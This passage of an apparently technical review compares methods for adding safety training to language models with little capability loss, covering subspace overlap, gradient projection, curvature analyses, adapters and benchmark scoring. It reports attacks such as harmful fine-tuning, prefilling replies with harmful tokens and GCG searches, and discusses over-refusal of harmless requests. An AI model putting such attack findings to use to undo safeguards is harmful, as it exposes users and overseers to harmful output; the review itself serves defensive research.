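| Llama-2-7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions make any kind of training more effective, whether useful or harmful. The table supports this. On average, the leading quarter produced 37% of the full rise in harm, compared with 17% for a random quarter. For maths, the shares were 29% and 19%. The leading directions may therefore matter somewhat more for safety than for maths, though the maths differences are too small to be sure.

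The contaminated data gives a more direct test. Suppose an update is (3, 4), where the first number improves maths and the second makes the model comply with harmful requests. Removing the second number leaves (3, 0), which eliminates the harmful compliance without affecting maths. But if both behaviours depend on the sum of the two numbers, removing the second reduces that sum from 7 to 3 and weakens both. Ponkshe and colleagues found something like the second case. As they removed more of the leading directions, maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Removing these directions lowered maths accuracy more than removing random ones did, but reduced harmfulness no faster. If harmful behaviour had its own subspace within the leading directions, harmfulness should have fallen faster than maths accuracy.

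They found the same pattern when they examined layers separately and when they used DPO for the safety tuning. But their safety-tuned models weren't very safe. Llama-2-7B scored 3.54 for harmfulness after safety tuning, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's chat model. The directions of such a weak edit may be a poor guide to those of a successful one. The experiments also projected updates after training, so the model couldn't learn the maths in some other way.

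### Comparing subspaces directly

A safety subspace could still exist outside the leading directions of the alignment update. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the updates with each other. From each update they took enough leading directions to hold a chosen share of its energy, and made them the columns of Q₁ and Q₂. The overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions. It is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if the smaller lies inside the larger. In d dimensions, two random subspaces have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d. For example, a line and a plane in three dimensions have an expected overlap of 2/3, so an overlap of 0.5 would be below chance.

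All the pairs overlapped more than expected by chance. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should share it, since one adds safety and the other removes it. But that pair did not have the largest overlap in any layer of any model. For the aligned models, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. This may be partly because both started from the same chat model and used the same training settings, whereas the alignment update came from a developer's much longer training. That explains less well the result for the safety-tuned models, where the useful update overlapped with the safety update more than the harmful update did.

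Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity on maths problems and on two sets of harmful prompts. In some cases, a harmful set overlapped more with the maths problems than with the other harmful set. Harmful and harmless prompts could still be distinguishable despite such overlap. For example, if harmless prompts produced activity near (2, 1) and (3, 1), and harmful ones near (1, 2) and (1, 3), both sets would span the whole plane, but the line x = y would separate them. The classifiers that NeST uses to choose neurons rely on this kind of difference. The result is therefore stronger evidence against separate subspaces than against linear separation.

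### Safety gradients that conflict with useful ones

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied gradients instead of finished updates in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They report that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, while gradients from useful tasks spread over many more directions. The two subspaces are often negatively correlated, so a step that helps with the task tends to reduce safety. Their method, SPF, removes the part of each task gradient that conflicts with safety during later fine-tuning. They report that it keeps task performance and recovers nearly all of the original safety.

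The same group took more detailed measurements in *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026). They decomposed safety gradients into singular directions and found that the 20 strongest held 86% of the energy in Llama-2-7B and 92% to 95% in three newer models. They also compared the gradient from a single general refusal with the average gradient from 256 harmful requests and refusals. The overlap between the two, on a measure like the one above, was between 0.75 and 0.94.

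Low rank isn't unique to safety gradients, however. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, one per token, so the gradient from a 30-token exchange can't have a rank above 30, whatever the exchange is about. A fair comparison of safety and task gradients would need the same number of tokens for each.

Their repair experiment is stronger evidence, and it involves an actual safety edit. Training on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 1.5% to 95.5%. Ten passes over a single refusal then reduced the rate to zero. When they mixed the harmful examples into maths training, the same repair lowered the rate from 93.6% to zero and left the maths score at 84.7. Using only the 20 strongest directions of the safety gradient restored safety to its earlier level. A small edit can therefore restore refusals with little effect on ability, at least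 in a model that refused before and may still have the mechanism for refusing. The listed measures don't include refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Two other papers report similar conflicts. *NeuronGuard* (2026) found that task and safety gradients partly opposed each other in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. When they do, its method picks one at random and removes the part that opposes the other. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) trained Llama-2 on ordinary instructions and compared the direction that improves the task with the direction that makes the model less safe. It suggests that a positive correlation between these two directions is the root cause of lost safety.

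### Keeping close to the alignment direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, use the alignment update itself to guide later training. They split each new update into a part along the alignment direction and a part at right angles to it, ΔW⊥, and add a penalty to the loss:

L = L_task + λ‖ΔW⊥‖²

They chose this because models stayed safe under much larger changes along the alignment direction than along directions learned from harmful data. Llama-2 could move 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along the harmful ones before safety broke down, Qwen-2 44 times and Gemma-2 67 times. They call the safe region a "narrow safety basin".

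When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on four tasks with 10% harmful data mixed in, the average share of unsafe answers was 35.5% with ordinary LoRA training and 6.9% with AsFT. AsFT also raised average task performance from 63.1 to 65.6. GuardSpace, the null-space method that Zhang, Yang and colleagues use to protect earlier safety training, did better on the maths task, with 3.6% unsafe answers compared with AsFT's 14.4%.

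But these results don't show that the alignment direction is special. In a space with billions of dimensions, a typical update has almost no component along a single given direction. The penalty therefore applies to nearly the whole update, and may work mainly by keeping the weights close to where they started. (The formula in the paper could also apply to each matrix separately, in which case the penalty would be zero for a square matrix of full rank.) Penalizing only movement along the alignment direction didn't improve safety, but penalizing movement along any other single direction probably wouldn't either. Replacing the alignment direction with a random one would be a useful control.

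The measured angles also don't appear to support the paper's claim that harmful updates are unusually orthogonal to alignment. Harmful updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.0006 with the alignment direction, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. But that random baseline seems too high. Even within one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, two random directions have a typical similarity of only about 0.0002, which is lower than the figure for harmful updates.

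Nearly every random direction is at right angles to the alignment direction, and AsFT builds on earlier work that found models stay safe under moderate random changes to their weights. Being at right angles to that direction therefore can't be what makes an update harmful.

### Whether the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Ponkshe and colleagues compare the subspaces of finished updates, and a subspace has no sign, so reversing an update leaves its overlap with every other update unchanged. Two gradients that point in opposite directions would therefore overlap completely on this measure, even though one undoes the other. The conflicts that the gradient studies report are compatible with the shared subspaces Ponkshe and colleagues found.

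It also matters when researchers apply a constraint. Projecting an update after training removes whatever the model learned through the forbidden directions, but if the constraint applies during training, the model can find another solution. In the example where maths depends on the sum of two weights, removing the second weight's change afterwards loses part of the improvement. If training can't change the second weight, the first can change more to compensate. AsFT and SPF both act during training, which may explain why they lost less task performance.

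A safety edit may still work when the safety and capability directions partly overlap. If the safety gradient and the gradient of a general loss have a cosine similarity of −0.2, an ordinary safety step raises the general loss. Projecting out the conflicting part of the safety gradient prevents this to first order and keeps 1 − 0.2² = 96% of the safety gain. Projection removes most of the gain only when the safety gradient lies mostly within the protected directions.

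If safety uses few directions and general ability uses many, protecting general ability during a safety edit is harder than protecting safety during later fine-tuning. The developer has more directions to guard, and the reference data may miss some of them.

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) offers a possible reason for the overlap. It argues that gradient-based training tends to lead different tasks towards the same subspace, which fits Ponkshe and colleagues' view that the leading directions serve learning in general. The overlap also affects methods that restore safety by adding a "safety vector" to a fine-tuned model's weights. *LSSF* (2026) notes that such vectors also contain parts that suppress general ability, so adding them can lower performance on the new task.

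Kim and colleagues accept that safety and usefulness overlap substantially, but changing coordinates still made a mask somewhat more specific to safety. Mou and colleagues compare LoRA updates with the old weights, but they use no general text, so the comparison doesn't show whether safety and capability occupy separate directions.

### How curvature can turn a safe step into a harmful one

Even a perfect separation at the start of training might not last. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* analyses this for later fine-tuning. It measures a change Δθ by how much it lowers the log-probability of the desired answers, which for small changes is about

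½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the model's output probabilities respond to each direction of change. Its leading eigenvectors span the sensitive subspace, and P is the projection onto them. Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss and H its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The paper's Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: a few eigenvalues of F are large and the rest add up to almost nothing.
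2. Initial orthogonality: the new task's gradient barely touches the sensitive subspace, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε for some small ε.
3. Curvature coupling: the curvature of the new task's loss pushes training into that subspace, so ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ for some γ above zero.

If training follows the gradient continuously for a time t, the weights move by

−tg + (t²/2)Hg + smaller terms

The first term avoids the sensitive subspace, but the second doesn't have to.

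Training can move parameters in a sensitive direction even when the initial gradient has no component in that direction. Suppose the new task has the loss L = −x − xy, and the damage to safety is 50y², so only y is sensitive. At the starting point (0, 0), the gradient of L is (−1, 0), so the first step increases x and leaves y unchanged. But once x is positive, increasing y also lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0), then to (0.2, 0.01) and then to about (0.30, 0.03).

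For small t, y grows as t²/2, so the damage grows as 12.5t⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. The paper proves that damage grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training whenever the three conditions hold and ε is small enough. It gives the rate as λγ²t⁴, where λ is the smallest of the large eigenvalues. But γ already includes the sensitivity, so the proof seems to support γ²t⁴.

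The paper calls the loss of safety "structurally inevitable" under these conditions, but the amount lost also depends on how the model is trained. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) reduced unsafe answers after fine-tuning from 16% to about 5% by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps, while maintaining task performance. This is consistent with the theory, since the damage is small when the weights don't move far.

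The conditions have less support. The paper reports that F has low rank, but it estimates F from 100 safe answers. If each answer contributes one gradient, the estimate's rank can't exceed 100 in a calculation with 4,096 dimensions. The conflicts between task and safety gradients also suggest that initial orthogonality often fails. When it fails, damage begins at first order and grows as t², which ordinary projection can address.

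The experiments measure how much each finished update overlaps with the sensitive directions, because the curvature coupling would take too much compute to calculate for these models. With full fine-tuning, this overlap was higher for most of the datasets that damaged safety, but not for one set of 100 ordinary instructions, which raised a Llama model's harmfulness score from 1.11 to 3.70. With LoRA, the overlap didn't clearly predict harmfulness. Training the same Llama model with LoRA on maths or on summarizing chats left its score at 1.10, contrary to the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increases harmfulness.

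### Fixed and refreshed projections

The same argument applies to a safety edit with the roles reversed. The gradient g then comes from the safety loss, and the sensitive subspace contains the directions that matter for general ability.

The theorem describes training without projection, although the paper presents it as a problem for null-space projection. In the example, a projection that removes the y component of every gradient keeps y at zero, so curvature can't move the weights in that direction and there is no damage. The theorem does show that an orthogonal first step isn't enough to prevent damage.

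A fixed projection fails when the sensitive direction turns. Suppose the damage is now 50(y − x²)². At the start, y is again the sensitive direction, so a fixed projection allows only x to change. Ten steps of 0.1 in x bring the weights to (1, 0), where the damage is 50. But as x grows, the sensitive direction turns to (−2x, 1). A projection that recomputes this direction before each step lets y rise along with x. After ten steps, the weights are at (1, 0.9) and the damage is 0.5.

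How much this matters depends on how quickly the directions turn relative to how far the edit moves the weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* recommends updating projections continuously but also states that the turning adds only minor corrections close to the starting point. In OGPSA's ablation, the gain in factual recall disappeared without a refresh, which suggests that the directions can turn enough to matter even in a short safety edit. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) instead uses a fixed safety subspace throughout the fine-tuning of guard models, which screen text for harmful content. It computes this subspace once, from the difference between the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts.

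Null-space methods such as NSPO are less exposed to this problem. NSPO constrains a layer's outputs rather than a loss, so the curvature of the loss matters mainly through the small errors that the cut-off allows. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* nevertheless includes NSPO among the first-order methods it criticizes. Refreshing the recorded inputs might not help, because the new recordings would come from the already edited model.

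A refreshed gradient projection has a similar limit. It prevents further damage, to first order, starting from the model's current weights, but doesn't reverse earlier damage. In the last example, nothing moves the weights from (1, 0.9) back to the undamaged point (1, 1). Moving them back would take a step that lowers the general loss, such as the one *SAVeR²* adds by training on reasoning problems alongside the safety data.

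## How the constraints compare on capability loss

The best evidence of how much capability each constraint preserves in practice comes from studies that train the same model on the same data with and without the constraint. Geometric arguments alone do not establish this. The widest such comparison for safety edits is Sun and colleagues' test of OGPSA, their gradient-projection method.

### Five methods on two models

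Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write refusals to 10,000 harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF. For DPO, they paired each refusal with the dataset's least safe answer to that request. They trained with SFT, with DPO, and with SFT followed by DPO, each in five ways: plain training of all the weights, the same training followed by averaging the old and new weights (merging), LoRA, plain training with 10,000 UltraFeedback examples mixed in, and projection.

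Four benchmarks measure safety and six measure general ability. The table gives the mean of each group and the paper's summary score, Avg. Gain.

| Training | Qwen: safety | Qwen: general | Qwen: Avg. Gain | Llama: safety | Llama: general | Llama: Avg. Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 55.8 | 56.9 | – | 62.7 | 49.3 | – |
| SFT, plain | 85.4 | 53.7 | 33.91 | 79.8 | 47.0 | 20.19 |
| SFT, merged | 73.6 | 55.5 | 21.91 | 69.9 | 48.7 | 9.80 |
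| SFT, LoRA | 88.1 | 52.5 | 36.42 | 77.7 | 45.6 | 12.60 |
| SFT, mixed data | 68.4 | 52.0 | 8.96 | 65.2 | 46.5 | 7.24 |
| SFT, projection | 83.1 | 55.7 | 39.06 | 80.1 | 48.7 | 31.50 |
| DPO, plain | 72.6 | 55.3 | 16.69 | 72.9 | 40.4 | 4.54 |
| DPO, merged | 63.3 | 56.2 | 6.60 | 70.2 | 48.5 | 8.99 |
| DPO, LoRA | 74.0 | 54.8 | 16.39 | 71.5 | 46.6 | 11.01 |
| DPO, mixed data | 60.9 | 56.0 | 4.44 | 56.5 | 50.0 | 1.82 |
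| DPO, projection | 78.9 | 56.5 | 31.44 | 73.8 | 49.2 | 24.93 |
| SFT then DPO, plain | 88.4 | 51.8 | 33.98 | 79.7 | 43.1 | 19.74 |
| SFT then DPO, merged | 77.6 | 54.5 | 23.86 | 72.7 | 48.2 | 11.72 |
| SFT then DPO, LoRA | 89.2 | 42.9 | 26.32 | 80.1 | 32.8 | 15.58 |
| SFT then DPO, mixed data | 73.7 | 54.1 | 18.99 | 69.2 | 48.0 | 16.82 |
| SFT then DPO, projection | 87.8 | 55.0 | 42.74 | 80.0 | 47.9 | 32.98 |

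Projection kept more general ability than plain training in all six comparisons, by 1.2 to 8.8 points. In five of them, the models were also about as safe as with plain training, or safer. In the sixth, SFT on Qwen, the average safety score was 2.3 points lower.

Results on individual benchmarks are less uniform. Plain training lowered factual recall (SimpleQA) every time, and projection restored it almost fully or raised it above its starting level. On instruction following (IFEval), projection kept Qwen within 1.3 points of its starting score of 64.33. Llama lost 3.5 to 9.6 points with projection and 10 to 26 with plain training, though merging did better than projection after SFT and after the two-stage sequence. On AdvGLUE, which uses sentences altered to mislead a model, projection made almost no difference to Qwen after SFT. Its score fell from 77.55 to 69.72 with projection and to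 69.48 without. Projection did prevent a large drop on Llama after DPO, where the score went from 46.30 to 49.59 with projection and to 33.17 without. MMLU changed little in most runs, but after SFT then DPO on Qwen it was 1.5 points lower with projection than without.

Surprisingly, mixing general data into SFT on Qwen gave less safety than plain training and also a lower general average, partly because the score on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) fell from 34.18 to 23.57. The answers in UltraFeedback, the general data, come from other chatbots, so training on them may itself change the model's capabilities.

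### How the summary score misleads

Avg. Gain is the average percentage change that also put OGPSA ahead of GPM:

Avg. Gain = (100/10) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)/bᵢ

where bᵢ and aᵢ are the scores on benchmark i before and after training. Dividing by bᵢ gives the most weight to benchmarks on which the model started badly. For Qwen, one extra point on SimpleQA, which started at 3.33, adds 3.0 to the summary. One extra point on WildChat, a set of toxic requests that Qwen at first refused only 16% of the time, adds 0.6. A point on MMLU adds 0.14.

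This weighting decides the comparison for SFT on Qwen, where projection leads plain training by 5.15 points:

| Benchmark | Plain SFT | Projection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | −7.63 | 0.84 | +8.47 |
| WildChat | 30.13 | 26.00 | −4.13 |
| StrongReject | 10.18 | 9.49 | −0.69 |
| XSTest | 3.28 | 3.36 | +0.08 |
| IFEval | −1.09 | −0.20 | +0.89 |
| Other five | −0.96 | −0.43 | +0.53 |
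| Avg. Gain | 33.91 | 39.06 | +5.15 |

The increase in SimpleQA accuracy from 0.79% to 3.61% accounts for more than the whole lead over plain SFT. Without that benchmark, plain SFT would score higher, 46.2 to 42.5, mostly because it refused more of the WildChat requests.

Extra refusals can also offset lost ability in the Avg. Gain score. After SFT then DPO with LoRA, Llama's IFEval score fell from 67.28 to 16.82, yet its Avg. Gain was 15.58. The merged model scored 62.11 on IFEval but had a lower Avg. Gain of 11.72. A Qwen model that refused every prompt would score 100 on the four safety benchmarks and zero on the other six. Its Avg. Gain would be +10.4, higher than three of the fifteen Qwen results in the main table. However, Sun and colleagues advise reading the summary score together with the individual results, and the plain averages still favour projection.

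### Why studies disagree about LoRA

Mou and colleagues and Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA made models safer with almost no loss of ability. But in Sun and colleagues' experiments, LoRA reduced general ability more than plain training did in five of the six comparisons. The gap was widest after SFT followed by DPO. On Llama, the IFEval score fell from 67.28 to 16.82 with LoRA and to 43.25 with plain training. On Qwen, it fell from 64.33 to 29.39 with LoRA and to 51.94 with plain training.

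Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. On MMLU, which both Mou and Sun report, SFT with LoRA lowered Qwen's and Llama's scores by about one point each in Mou's experiments and two in Sun's. The large losses in Sun's SFT runs were on SimpleQA and IFEval, which Mou and colleagues didn't use. The two studies' results differ much more for full training. Llama's MMLU score fell by 45 points in Mou's experiment, largely because of refusals and wrongly formatted answers, but by only one point in Sun's. Mou's study therefore compared LoRA with a much weaker baseline.

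The learning rate is the most likely cause of the remaining differences. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same rate for LoRA and full training, Mou and colleagues used a rate ten times as high for LoRA, and Sun and colleagues used one a hundred times as high (0.0001 against 0.000001). Thinking Machines found that the best ratio of LoRA's rate to full training's was about ten. LoRA thus looked best when its rate was relatively low and worst when its rate was relatively high. Shuttleworth and colleagues also found that LoRA no longer forgets less than full training at high learning rates.

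The two-stage LoRA runs look overtrained. Both models scored almost 100 on StrongReject, and Llama refused 80.8% of the WildChat requests, compared with 59.4% after plain training. Qwen answered no SimpleQA questions correctly. Llama scored 10.27 on GPQA, where guessing among four options would give 25, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers to many questions. Repeating these runs at a tenth of the learning rate would be an easy way to check for overtraining.

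The training objective may have contributed too. Qwen's IFEval score was 51.39 after SFT with LoRA and 61.55 after DPO with LoRA, so it collapsed only when the two were run in sequence. The other two studies' comparisons don't include that sequence. The data also differed in size and style. Model size can't explain the conflict between Mou's and Sun's results, since both used the same two models, but it might explain why LoRA failed on Xue and Mirzasoleiman's 1.5-billion-weight model. Longer training is an unlikely cause, since Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained with LoRA for ten passes over the data, while Sun and colleagues used three for SFT and one for DPO. Mou and colleagues varied LoRA's rank and found only a slight effect.

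### What a fair comparison needs

A weaker edit usually reduces general ability less, whatever constraint produced it. Suppose safety rises in proportion to the size of the update, while the loss of ability grows with the square of that size, as it would near a point where ability is at its peak. If the full update adds 40 points of safety and removes 8 points of ability, an update half the size adds 20 and removes 2. A constraint that only halved the update would then appear to remove three-quarters of the alignment tax.

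Researchers can compare constraints fairly by measuring capability loss at equal safety. A single training run rarely lands on the desired safety level, so they need to plot capability against safety for several runs or checkpoints of each method. One constraint is better than another if its curve is higher at the safety levels that matter. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of unnecessary refusals, applies a simple version of this. It adjusts the strength of SCANS, a competing method that changes a model's internal activity, until the model is about as safe as those trained with other methods.

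Comparing methods at equal safety can change which one appears to lose less capability. When Mou and colleagues trained Qwen with DPO, adding 12,000 general preference pairs to full training gave an attack success rate of 29.95% on WildJailbreak, almost the same as LoRA's 29.40%. Compared with this fully trained model, LoRA scored 2.4 points higher on competition maths, 1.0 lower on programming and level on MMLU. The fully trained model was safer on two other sets of jailbreaks, with attack success rates of 10.46% against LoRA's 15.11% and 11.74% against 15.80%. LoRA's advantage in SFT on Llama is much more robust, because the LoRA and fully trained models were almost equally safe.

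Two controls would show what the constraint adds. The first is a smaller unconstrained update, W₀ + αΔW with α between 0 and 1. The second is a constraint of the same size built from random directions, neurons or singular vectors. If the random version does as well, choosing them carefully did not help. The random control matters most for null-space projection, masks and adapters. It matters less for OGPSA, where removing two random directions would be almost identical to plain training.

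Sun and colleagues' merged models serve as the first control, but at only one merging strength. In all six comparisons, the projected model's safety average was 3.6 to 15.7 points higher than the merged model's, while its general average was about the same (between 0.3 points lower and 0.8 higher). A sweep over α would be more convincing, because merging in different proportions might give a better trade-off between safety and general performance.

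No study of safety edits meets the whole standard. Xue and Mirzasoleiman come closest to the standard for trade-off curves, since they plot every checkpoint and compare the best trade-offs, but they use only one learning rate and test no jailbreaks. Mou and colleagues trace a curve for full SFT by adding between 4,000 and 20,000 general examples, and find that ability steadily improves and safety declines as they add more. Niu and colleagues compare null-space projection with a KL penalty at only one strength. Gu and colleagues test random singular vectors, which reproduced much of their method's benefit. Ponkshe and colleagues test random subspaces, but they project updates only after training.

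### Adapters at equal parameter budgets

In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared a broader range of adapter methods, including orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT). They trained models on 50,000 maths examples or 23,000 medical ones, so the results concern retention in general, not safety edits. They measured general ability as the mean score on three tests of instruction following, factual questions and reasoning. The table shows the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) results for the Qwen2.5-7B base model.

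| Method | Trained weights (millions) | Maths | General after maths | Medicine | General after medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 35.30 | 46.97 | 46.36 | 46.97 |
| Full training | 7,610 | 50.63 | 34.22 | 53.63 | 34.41 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 20.2 | 42.47 | 39.22 | 47.91 | 36.06 |
| KeepLoRA, rank 8 | 20.2 | 40.53 | 43.75 | 45.60 | 47.09 |
| PiSSA, rank 8 | 20.2 | 44.53 | 24.78 | 26.16 | 18.05 |
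| OFT, blocks of 32 | 17.6 | 46.93 | 44.37 | 48.63 | 42.40 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40.4 | 44.87 | 34.91 | 47.86 | 34.86 |
| OFT, blocks of 64 | 35.7 | 46.23 | 35.97 | 49.47 | 39.11 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 80.7 | 45.37 | 38.21 | 49.48 | 35.50 |
| OFT, blocks of 128 | 71.9 | 47.77 | 36.98 | 52.40 | 36.88 |

With about 20 million trained weights, OFT learned more than LoRA and forgot less in both maths and medicine. In maths, the size of its advantage depended on the block size. Doubling the block size from 32 to 64 lowered general ability by 8.4 points without improving maths, which left OFT only about a point ahead of LoRA on each measure. Each result comes from one run, and all adapters shared a learning rate, so it's hard to tell a real effect of block size from noise. The medical results are steadier. OFT with blocks of 64 and LoRA with rank 32 learned equally well, but OFT kept 3.6 points more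 general ability. Qiu and Liu, who co-wrote the paper, also developed OFT.

KeepLoRA, which keeps updates away from the leading directions of the original weights, preserved general ability completely after medical training, but the model learned no medicine. Retention alone is therefore a poor measure. PiSSA, which starts from those leading directions, did the most damage.

On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, OFT with blocks of 32 lost about 12 points of general ability and gained 3 in maths, while full training lost 13 and gained 6. LoRA made this model worse at maths, which suggests the shared learning rate didn't suit it.

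Some of this forgetting may come from the length of the answers. After SFT, the fully trained Llama scored 12.7 on WinoGrande, a two-option test where guessing would score about 50. The training taught the models to write long solutions, but the general tests allowed a context of only 1,024 tokens, so many answers may have been cut off before the model reached a conclusion.

Reinforcement learning affected capability more than any constraint did. On Qwen, full training, LoRA and OFT all gained about 12 points in maths, and general ability rose by 1.3 to 1.9 points. This is another reason to separate the effect of Niu and colleagues' projection from that of the reinforcement learning it was applied to.

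Huang and colleagues also scaled down finished updates. For OFT with blocks of 32, reducing the rotation at α = 0.4 raised both maths (46.93 to 48.10) and general ability (44.37 to 47.53), which removed the capability loss entirely. Early stopping didn't do the same, because general ability fell early in training and most of the maths gains came later. Early checkpoints are therefore a weaker control than a scaled-down final update.

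In an earlier version of the work, Huang and colleagues randomly dropped blocks from the OFT update at a rate of 0.4. After medical training, this raised general ability from 42.40 to 47.45 and the medical score from 48.63 to 49.86. After maths training, it raised general ability to 47.27 but lowered the maths score to 44.23. A method can thus recover a lot of ability without identifying which directions matter. Safety edits may tolerate reduction less well, since merging lowered Qwen's StrongReject score after SFT from 90.48 to 66.65.

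To look for a cause of the forgetting, Huang and colleagues compared the models' internal activity on general text before and after training. They rotated one set of activity to match the other as closely as possible, then measured the remaining difference. Models with larger differences tended to forget more (a correlation of 0.71 over 20 checkpoints), and OFT had smaller differences than LoRA or full training. But LoRA forgot slightly less than full training despite having a larger average difference, so the measure doesn't fully explain how the methods rank.

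### What the benchmarks leave out

The most important omission from capability tests is the refusal of harmless requests. A refusal is a loss of capability for a nurse asking about a fatal dose, but exams and maths problems rarely include questions that sound dangerous. Gu and colleagues' two versions of circuit breakers scored almost the same on conversation and maths, but one answered 84% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous and the other 96%.

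Sun and colleagues use XSTest, a benchmark designed to detect exaggerated refusals, but they include only its unsafe prompts and count each full or partial refusal as a success, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Their projection raised Qwen's XSTest score after DPO from 87.0 to 94.5, but the comparison doesn't show whether the model also refused more harmless prompts. Niu and colleagues don't measure refusals of harmless prompts either, and Mou and colleagues don't report how often they occurred.

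A fair comparison would therefore add a third measurement, the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answers, and would compare that share only between methods that are equally safe. Counting refusals separately from wrong answers on the ordinary benchmarks would also help. SimpleQA strongly affects Sun and colleagues' conclusions, so it matters whether plain training made Qwen forget facts or made it unwilling to state them.

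The models in these comparisons are small, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Within that range, Sun and colleagues found no clear trend between model size and the capability lost to plain SFT. Plain SFT lowered IFEval by 24% of its starting value on the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen, 6% on the 3-billion and 11% on the 7-billion. Projection recovered most or all of the loss at each size, with scores of 23.84, 53.97 and 63.03 compared with starting scores of 22.55, 54.71 and 64.33. On the 3-billion model, however, projection lowered the score for helpful, honest and harmless answers from 80.45 to 78.75.

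## Whether constraints block shortcut solutions

A safety edit can leave every benchmark score intact and still teach the model the wrong thing. Developers want refusal training to produce a model that declines harmful requests in any wording and helps with everything else. But the loss only measures how likely the model is to give the example answers, and several shortcut solutions also make those answers likely.

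### The shortcuts at issue

When a model is trained only on harmful prompts, the simplest shortcut is to refuse every request. A null-space projector built from ordinary requests should block most of this, since it keeps the model's answers to those requests nearly unchanged. The model may still refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, because these can activate directions that the ordinary requests never do.

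Preference training offers another shortcut. DPO lowers the probability of a rejected answer as a whole, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so making one token unlikely can be enough. In an extreme example from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), the first token of a harmful answer has probability 0, so the whole answer does too, even if the model would certainly write the rest once given that token. RoPO, which fixes the angles between neurons to discourage reward hacking, can still lower the probability of an opening word.

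Refusal training can similarly teach a model little more than to start with a refusal. Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour in general, as in emergent misalignment.

### Refusals a few words deep

Llama-2-7B-Chat begins its reply to 96.1% of harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues found that such openings prevent most harmful replies even in a model with no safety training. The Llama-2-7B base model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when its reply was started with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore look safe after learning only a few opening words. The researchers also compared the output probabilities of the chat and base models at each token of harmful answers, and found most of the difference in the first few tokens.

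Neither of the usual training methods penalises this shortcut. People don't write training examples that start to help with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it isn't penalised for how it would continue from one.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an additional explanation. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient for the score of the correct next token has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If "I" has a probability of 0.01 as the first word of a reply, the gradient is 0.99. If the expected word after "I cannot" has a probability of 0.95, the gradient there is only 0.05. The real difference is smaller, because later tokens in the paper's measurements had probabilities nearer 0.5,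 and so gradients nearer 0.5 as well.

Qi and colleagues deepened the refusals by changing the training data. They trained the model to refuse 256 harmful requests and, half the time, put up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with its original answers. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same collection of requests.

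| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 10 tokens supplied | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| First 20 tokens supplied | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG (automated search for an attack text) | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Varying the sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Changing the training procedure can also help. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models with DPO in stages, and its measure of how strongly they suppress unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 rose from an average of 3.3 to 9.0. However, in October 2026, *ShallowDefend* (2026) still described safety alignment in current models as shallow.

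A constraint on the weights doesn't directly address this shortcut, because a model uses the same matrices at every token position, and a change that affects only a few opening words probably needs few directions. An ordinary attack success rate may not reveal the shortcut. A better test would compare models with confined and unconfined edits that refuse plain harmful requests equally often, by starting their responses with the first 5 to 40 tokens of harmful answers.

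### What a constraint has to forbid

A constraint blocks a shortcut only if every version of the shortcut needs a forbidden direction. A small example shows why this is hard to achieve. Suppose a model predicts a label y, which is 1 or −1, from two features that both equal y in the training data. One is genuine and will still predict the label later, while the other is spurious. With weights w₁ and w₂, the loss is

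½(1 − w₁ − w₂)²

Both weights have the same gradient, so gradient descent from (0, 0) raises them together until they reach (0.5, 0.5). If the spurious feature later reverses, their contributions cancel and the prediction is zero. Freezing the spurious weight at zero prevents this, because training then ends at (1, 0).

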